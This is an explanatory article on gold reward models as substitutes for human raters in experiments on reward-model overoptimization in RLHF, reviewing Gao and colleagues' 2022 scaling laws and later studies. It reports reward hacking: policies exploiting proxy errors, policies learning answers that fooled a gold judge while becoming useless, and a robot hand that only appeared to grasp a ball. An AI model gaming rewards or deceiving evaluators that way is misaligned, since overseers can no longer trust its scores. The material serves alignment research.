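# Gold reward models as stand-ins for human evaluators in experiments on overoptimization

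## Reward models, human evaluators and the gold-model substitute

A gold reward model is a neural network whose scores researchers treat as the truth during an experiment, in place of human judgments. The experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train a chatbot using people's judgments of its answers. Those judgments contain errors, and training can push the chatbot toward answers that people overrate. Measuring this effect takes many judgments, and a gold model supplies them at a much lower cost than paid evaluators. How well the results apply to people depends on how closely the network's errors resemble theirs.

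### From preferences to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in large collections of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful. RLHF then adds three steps: collecting feedback, modeling the reward and optimizing the policy (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The policy is the model being trained, whose outputs the evaluators judge.

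Feedback usually takes the form of comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second, longer answer. The label records only that preference, so it doesn't show whether the user was rewarding the right name, the caution or the length.

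A reward model turns thousands of such labels into a score for any output. Engineers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with a layer that produces a single number, r. To fit it they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

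The simplest way to use the finished reward model is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs for the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy's weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the initial policy, because a reward model is less reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

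The usual measure of that drift is the KL divergence. For an initial policy p and an optimized policy q, it is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that kept only a tenth of its former outputs, each at ten times its old probability, would be 2.3 nats from the initial policy.

For best-of-n a short calculation gives the figure. Take an output whose score beats a fraction u of everything the initial policy produces. Keeping the top one of n makes that output n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs yields

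KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 to about 10, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. Several papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The bound can be far too high when outputs repeat. For example, a model with two equally likely outputs can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. For long answers, which seldom repeat, the bound is close to the true divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and derives counterparts for other measures of divergence.

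### Two errors in one score

A reward model in this role is a proxy: it stands in for the evaluator whose labels it learned from. Three quantities then need separate names. True quality, V, is how good an output is by the standard the evaluator should apply. Human judgment, H, is what the evaluator makes of it, and the proxy score, P, is the number from the proxy reward model. On a common scale,

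P − V = (P − H) + (H − V)

The first bracket is fitting error, the difference between the proxy's score and the evaluator's. The second is evaluator error, the difference between the evaluator's score and the output's actual quality.

Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, but it sounds confident, so a person gives it 7 and the proxy gives it 8. The proxy's score is three points too high, with one point from fitting error and two from evaluator error. A plainer answer deserves 6 and gets 6 from both the person and the proxy. Best-of-2 picks the confident answer, which is one point worse. More labels might bring the proxy's score down to 7, matching the person's, but best-of-2 would still pick the worse answer.

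There is evidence that confidence sways people this way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared outputs of varying assertiveness and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also skewed their judgment of how many errors an output contained. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from what people approve of, which can differ from what is actually desirable, so a policy can gain by exploiting the difference.

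How much harm an error in the proxy does depends on which outputs it affects. Liu and colleagues stress that the average error over the labeled comparisons is the wrong thing to watch, because optimization favors outputs with high scores, including those that the proxy overrates. Some of these may have been rare or absent among the outputs that people labeled. Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy score keeps rising while the score that matters falls.

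All this assumes that V exists apart from H, and whether it does depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. V is then what the designers would have said, and disagreement among annotators counts as noise. Annotators may instead supply evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true, in which case the facts determine V. Or they may hold authority, as a representative sample of the public with standing to decide how the system should behave. In that role, there is no independent standard by which their decision could be wrong, and their differences are part of what the designers should respect. A person with such authority can still misread an answer, but evaluator error is much clearer for a factual question than for a matter of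 taste.

### Putting a gold model in the human's place

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. Estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires measurements at many points. The gold model scores two outputs, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred output in a synthetic label, meaning a label from a program or model instead of a person. They train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels, optimize against the proxy, and then score the results with the gold model.

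The method is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labeled pairs.

Such an experiment has two scores, gold and proxy, but the real situation has three quantities. One score therefore has to represent two of these quantities, and there are two ways to assign the scores.

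| | Gold as human | Gold as truth |
|---|---|---|
| True quality, V | gold score | gold score |
| Human judgment, H | gold score | proxy score |
| Proxy score, P | proxy score | proxy score |
| Fitting error, P − H | measured | zero |
| Evaluator error, H − V | zero | proxy's error stands in for it |

The gold-as-human reading treats the gold model as a replacement for the person and the proxy as a model fitted to that person. Gao and colleagues present their work this way, writing that the gold model "plays the role of humans". But the gold model also supplies the final score, so human judgment and true quality are the same number, and H − V is zero by construction. In the example above, the experiment would record a true quality of 7 for the confident answer and an error of one point, omitting the other two points of error.

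Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out the mismatch between labels and human intent. Posting as leogao in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao wrote that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what people want.

A proxy's total error can be smaller than its measured fitting error, because the fitting error and the evaluator error can have opposite signs. A small proxy that failed to learn people's preference for confidence might score the example answer at 5. Its fitting error would be −2 and the evaluator error +2, so its score would be right by accident.

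The more ambitious gold-as-truth reading treats the gold score as true quality and the proxy's mistakes as stand-ins for those of a fallible person. An experiment read this way bears directly on evaluator error, but only if a small network makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. The causes of those mistakes differ. A proxy errs because it has few parameters, was trained on a limited set of labels and scores outputs unlike those in its training data. Casper and colleagues attribute human mistakes to causes including haste, inattention, missing information and susceptibility to persuasive answers. These different causes could still produce similar mistakes, but researchers would have to check whether they do.

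Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made a closely related substitution. To study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, they used small models in place of the people, fine-tuning them on correct labels and then having them supervise much larger models. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. They warn that the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from the errors people will make. In particular, a future model will probably represent human behavior well internally, which could make human mistakes easier to copy than a small network's. If so, a strong model's success at avoiding a weak model's errors is only limited evidence that it would avoid a person's.

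### Random and systematic error

Evaluators can err randomly or systematically, and the difference matters more for optimization than the overall error rate. Random errors are independent from one judgment to the next. If a hundred people rate the answer worth 5, each with an independent error of typically two points, their average will typically be off by only 0.2. Systematic errors depend on features of the output. If all hundred people add two points for a confident tone, the average is 7, and adding more raters with the same bias won't correct it. Casper and colleagues note that annotators' mistakes can be correlated in this way. In their example, people who had to choose text satisfying certain constraints came to prefer evasive answers.

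Gold-model experiments have been much more informative about random error. Gao and colleagues used none in their labels, so the output with the higher gold score always won. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with and without noise. In the noisy version, the label follows the Bradley–Terry probability, so mistakes are common when two gold scores are close and rare when they are far apart. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Noise affects only a constant in the guaranteed gain. This result is reassuring about careless annotators, but it does not extend to biased ones, because the noisy labels still favor the output with the higher gold score, and a proxy can recover the gold ranking from enough of them.

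Statisticians often give each annotator a reliability parameter, and Liu and colleagues describe several versions, but this refinement has a similar limit. A low value makes an annotator's choices more erratic without changing the underlying ranking of outputs, which is the same for everyone. The parameter therefore cannot represent a bias that all annotators share.

Random error does not vanish entirely in practice either. A proxy learns from a finite set of labels, and its weights can pick up chance errors in that set. These errors then act like a bias of the proxy and are just as open to exploitation, although fresh labels would remove them. Errors that depend on the particular example are harder to remove. Burns and colleagues say the errors in their weak models' labels are of this kind and are much harder to address than uniform label noise.

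Averaging over several reward models has the same problem when the models are similar. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines which part of the error remains after averaging and how much a limited search can gain from it. It cites Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, partly because all its members came from the same underlying language model.

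Whether a gold model can stand in for people therefore depends on how its errors compare with theirs in three respects. The first is structure, meaning which features of an output sway the judgment and whether different evaluators make the same mistake. The second is the size of the rarest errors, because one wildly overrated output is enough to mislead a search through 60,000. The third is how easily the errors can be exploited. An error does damage only if best-of-n or reinforcement learning can find the outputs that trigger it, and outputs that fool a network may be easier or harder to find than outputs that fool a person.

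## The 2022 experiment that put a gold reward model in place of people

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had not measured it carefully, because measuring it takes so many human judgments. If one policy's answers beat another's 52% of the time, then after 2,500 comparisons the standard error is one percentage point, so the lead is only two standard errors. Those 2,500 comparisons produce just one data point on one curve. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted whole curves for reward models of many sizes, trained on varying amounts of data.

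### How the experiment worked

The gold model came from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. A network with 6 billion parameters learned from these comparisons to score any answer.

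The gold reward model came from InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues used it as a proxy for human judgment and trained their policy against it with PPO and a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues defined its scores as the ground truth.

Their policy, a GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs without noise. The team had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They left two smaller proxies out of the analysis because these did hardly better than chance.

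They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, with best-of-n and with PPO, setting the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs. The gold model scored the results. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1.25 therefore means the average answer improved by 1.25 standard deviations, as measured by the gold model.

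For best-of-n, one pool of N answers is enough to estimate the whole curve of gold score against n, up to n = N. Once the answers are sorted by proxy score, counting gives the probability that the answer in each position would have the highest proxy score in a random draw of n. The expected gold score for that n is the average of the gold scores, weighted by these probabilities. This method needs a gold score for every answer in the pool. A network can score tens of thousands of answers to one question with little compute, but asking people to do so would be impractical.

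### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. A simple case shows why the square root is natural. If optimization shifts a normal distribution of scores upward by δ standard deviations without changing its shape, the KL divergence is δ²/2, so the improvement is proportional to d. When gold scores are normal with standard deviation one, the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved has the same form, √2·d.

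The measured gold scores started out rising, then flattened and fell. For best-of-n the curve that fitted them was

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, and α and β are positive coefficients fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/2β, as its height.) With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak has a height of 1.25 and is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to best-of-1,400.

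| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first ten samples bring most of the gain. In this example, the gold score would return to zero only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n therefore overoptimizes slowly, at least when measured in samples.

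For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The formula cannot be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes this problem, but that version predicted the later part of the curve much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which added a third coefficient, but the best fits had exponents so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

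A curve with two free coefficients can fit many datasets after the fact, so the strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. In the example above, the early data would have ended just before the peak, so the formula would have had to predict a fall that had not yet appeared in the data. However, the extrapolation in d is fairly small, because taking sixty times as many samples increases d by only 30%. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and checked the predictions against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

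The proxy scores were harder to predict. They rose roughly linearly with d, but a straight line did not fit well enough, and extrapolations were too low. The formulas therefore describe the gold model's scores for the optimized answers much better than the proxy scores that the optimizer maximizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to *direct alignment* methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The paper used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers as the gold score. The formula fitted these rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

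*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or have no turning point. The shape depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy score, so the shape found with one pair of networks may not hold for a person and a network.

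### What moved the peak

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 pairs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for all proxy sizes, so only β varied. A smaller β means a later and higher peak. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 doubles both the peak's distance, to d = 5, and its height, to 2.5.

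Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw the same tendency with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and their proxies were judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score without reasoning first. With larger proxy judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but every policy had overoptimized by the end of training.

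Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. Repeating the same comparisons did not make up for having too few. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which is the same amount of training as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

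Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later filled this gap with their law for the peak. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them, but their results only weakly supported this.

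A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. The two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. This is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

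Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given amount of improvement or overoptimization. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, where each update starts from the previous policy. Some of the divergence may come from changes to the policy that are unrelated to reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

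In the runs with a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalized policy that settled at a given divergence got no higher a gold score than an unpenalized one stopped at the same divergence. It did get a higher proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. This result may be fragile. In the comments on a post by Gao and colleagues, Gao wrote that the team had also seen it in other environments, but that some other training settings did not produce it. A KL penalty also did not prevent overoptimization in the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

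**Fresh labels.** Developers often pause training, collect labels on the current policy's answers and fit a new proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test this but worked out what their formula implies. Suppose a run of total distance d consists of k equal rounds, that α and β stay the same in each, and that distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

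Splitting the run into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. With the coefficients used above for reinforcement learning, splitting the run to the peak into two rounds would add about 1.2 to a gold score of 1.8. The benefit cannot keep growing with k, because the formula fails at very short distances. The benefit also depends on an evaluator that gives lower scores to the answers the last proxy overrated. The gold model does this by definition, but people who overrate confident answers would do so in every round.

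### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues used those categories to interpret the two coefficients.

The mildest way is *regressional*. The proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. If the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, the true score improves less than the proxy score but still rises whenever the proxy score does. Because this mechanism cannot make the true score fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise in their proxies was not normally distributed or a different mechanism was at work.

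Gao and colleagues favored a different mechanism, *extremal* Goodhart. A proxy that is accurate on ordinary outputs may be badly wrong on extreme ones, and optimization moves the policy toward the extremes. Suppose longer answers were always better among the pairs in the training data. The proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would then write answers longer than any in the data. Eventually the extra length would stop improving the answers or make them worse, but the proxy would still reward it. In other experiments with the InstructGPT prompts, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

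On this account, β mostly measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, which would explain why β shrinks as the proxy grows. This fits the curves, but the experiment did not test it directly. When a reader asked what the heavily optimized answers looked like, Gao replied that the team had not done much qualitative analysis, so we know how large the proxies' errors were on average but not which features of an answer caused them. Another reader doubted that the different Goodhart effects separate neatly into two coefficients. Gao partly agreed, writing that one simple kind of noise could be separated cleanly but the rest was "a bit blurry".

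Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, *model insufficiency*, a simplified relationship fitted to limited data breaks down outside the range of those data. This describes a small network trained on 90,000 pairs. Human judges did not learn their standards from those pairs, so there is no reason to expect them to extrapolate as the network does.

In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the proxy and true quality is different at extreme values. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. People plausibly have similar limits. An annotator may judge short arguments well but be unable to judge a long technical one. The annotator's approval would then stop tracking quality at about the point where checking becomes too hard. True quality could therefore fall with human evaluators too, but the experiment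 doesn't show where the fall would begin.

### What a gold model assumes about the evaluator

A gold reward model acts as a single, consistent rater, whereas InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. Those contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict people whose labels they have not seen, by splitting the contractors into five groups and training on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and of those in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. On ordinary answers, then, a reward model predicts an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would. This result does not extend to answers selected for their extreme scores, and the model replaces the annotators' disagreements with a single ranking.

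The ranking is also transitive, meaning that if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The majority preferences of a group of people may not be. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. The InstructGPT contractors ranked several answers at once, so each contractor's ranking for a prompt was consistent, but cycles could still arise across contractors or across one contractor's judgments on different days.

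The gold model is also perfectly repeatable. An answer that scores even a thousandth of a point higher wins every time, whereas a person facing two nearly equal answers may choose either. This makes the labels unrealistically free of noise, though perhaps not disastrously so. Aouad and colleagues found that their law for the peak still fitted well, though slightly less closely, when noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

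Other things are missing altogether:

- The gold model doesn't get tired or bored, so the last of 60,000 answers gets the same treatment as the first.
- It has no deadline. A hurried person may skim a long answer and judge it by its opening or its layout.
- It scores each answer alone, so neither the other answer in the pair nor the order of presentation can affect the result.
- It never changes. Annotators may drift in their standards as the work goes on, and they may also learn.

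Some of these omissions may make the experiment too optimistic, and others too pessimistic. Fatigue and haste would make labels worse, and a proxy trained on those labels would probably be easier to exploit. Leaving out learning could make the experiment too pessimistic, because someone who has seen the same flattering phrase in fifty answers may start to mark it down, while a fixed network will keep rewarding it.

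The gold model can also misjudge answers. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado. The proxy, a model with 12 million parameters, scored the tornado far above the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The experiment defines this combination of a higher proxy score and a lower gold score as overoptimization. With n = 30,000, the selected answer was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it had given the sponge. Almost anyone who knows the riddle would disagree, but the experiment has no way to detect this, so the error enters the results as a gain in quality. One example can't show how common such errors are.

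### The authors' limits, and the reading that the results support

In the comments on the post, Gao divided the possible failures of human feedback into three gaps. A reward model becomes less reliable on outputs unlike its training data. It may also fail to fit its training data. And the data may not reflect what people intended. The gold-model setup leaves out this third gap. The paper's example of it is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback in 2017, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball and still won the approval of the people watching. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have had no fitting error, but the hand would still have failed to grasp the ball.

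The version of the paper that Gao and colleagues published in 2023 warns that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. If the proxy were an exact copy of the gold model, the two scores would always agree and the experiment would show no overoptimization, however inaccurate both were. "Lower bound" is a little too strong as a general claim, since a proxy's fitting error can happen to cancel an evaluator's error. But cancellation would have to be common to overturn the warning, and networks of the same family seem more likely to share errors than to offset them. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones.

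They were equally cautious about adversarial behavior, in which a policy actively manipulates its evaluator. They wrote that their models were too weak for this and that the fitted laws might break down for models capable of it. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, policies trained against proxies that reason before scoring did learn to produce answers that fooled the gold judge itself. The gold score kept rising as the answers became useless, so it never showed the drop that usually signals overoptimization.

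All the reported experiments used the InstructGPT setting, so the curves could have been peculiar to one set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mention that they saw similar-looking results in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of web searches. Later experiments with other models make it unlikely that the rise and fall was an accident of the InstructGPT setting. Those experiments don't help with the missing gap, because their gold scores also come from models.

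The results favor a restricted form of the gold-as-human reading. They show how far one can optimize against an imperfect copy of a consistent evaluator before that evaluator's scores for the answers decline, and how a larger copy or more labels delays the decline. Developers who train reward models on human labels face this problem, and the experiment is good evidence about its general shape. The values of α and β are specific to the networks that produced them. Whether a curve drawn from human judgments would have a similar peak is a separate empirical question.

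The experiment offers no comparable support for the gold-as-truth reading. That reading holds only if the proxy's mistakes resemble a person's, and the experiment did not compare the two. The smooth fall in β with proxy size can't be extended to a human evaluator, because it relates β to parameter count within one family of networks, all trained on the same labels, and a person has no parameter count.

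## Later gold-model experiments and the mistakes a gold model shares with its proxy

OpenAI kept its gold model private, so researchers who wanted to repeat the 2022 experiment had to find another. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a public set of data and models for simulating human feedback. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their policy had 1.4 billion. In some runs they added noise by reversing 25% of the gold model's labels, because the rate of disagreement among human annotators is often about 25% or higher.

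"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one. The experiments used five proxies trained on the same labels with different random seeds, and optimized against either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, neither method led to a fall in the gold score, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Optimizing against the plain average avoided a fall only when the labels were clean. With PPO, the first two methods reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

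Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used the same gold model to study four rounds of training with fresh labels. Gao and colleagues had only calculated what such labels might achieve. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the team then trained a new proxy and ran PPO against it. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Gold scores rose from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third. Overoptimization shrank, but some remained after four rounds in every variant. The experiment probably overstates what fresh human labels can achieve, because the gold model marked down whatever the last proxy had overrated, and people would not always do so.

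### Chatbots in the evaluator's place

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, built their own 8-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on its labels. To measure where the proxies failed, they classed an answer as unsupported if it contained a token (a word or part of a word) that would almost never have appeared at that point in the proxy's training data. In three repeated runs, the proxy's preference matched the gold model's in 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on. This is much more direct evidence that proxies fail by extrapolating badly, which the 2022 curves had only suggested.

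An appendix to the same paper, headed "Non-Synthetic Setting", uses GPT-4o as its evaluator. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and had GPT-4o compare policies from different points in training. The ordinary PPO policy beat the initial model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and in 46.8% after 158 steps. Dai and colleagues call this four-point drop a severe decline, but with 500 comparisons the standard error of each rate would be more than two points. Their own method, which penalizes unsupported tokens, reached 57.5% and then 61.5%. They describe these figures as performance "under human evaluation", although GPT-4o, not a person, judged the answers.

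In most of the experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels. In one experiment, they instead used GPT-4.1 nano both to label the training pairs and to judge the final summaries. Ordinary PPO then beat the reference summaries 57.0% of the time, and their corrected method did so 70.4% of the time. With the gold reward model, the figures were 62.9% and 73.6%.

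Changing the evaluator in this way tests whether a result depends on one particular network, and here the same method performed better under both evaluators. But the new evaluator is still a language model, so the test can't detect errors that language models share.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model and asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They began with a simplified problem. The gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average no more than 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt. The data carry no information about answers outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best anyone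 can do is pick the top answer among the roughly 2pM others, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The KL budget, K, sets a separate limit of σ√(2K). Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

A policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) answers takes about M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. Choosing from that ranking gains about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and M are large. Because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain differs from the limit by a factor of about √2 at most. In practice, the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

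They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, split each set into 300 pairs, and used the gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label the pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. To test each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers in favor of high proxy scores and approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

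They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peak scores for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noise, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noise, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
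| 4B, no noise, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, because each fit uses ten trained proxies and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy trained on noisy labels, log M fits slightly better. For the larger proxies without noise, statistical tests favored √log M. In either case the returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

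The team increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement therefore comes from more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts might have helped much less. The experiment also went only up to best-of-8,192, a divergence of at most about 8 nats, while log M is 12.6 for the largest dataset. If the best-trained proxies would have peaked at larger n, the measured peaks are too low.

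The law did not require the gold scores to be normally distributed. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

### Simulated noise and human bias

In the noisy runs of Aouad and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Under the same formula, two simulated annotators labeling the same pairs independently would agree on 55% to 66% of them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answers were different, but the experiment seems to have used enough noise.

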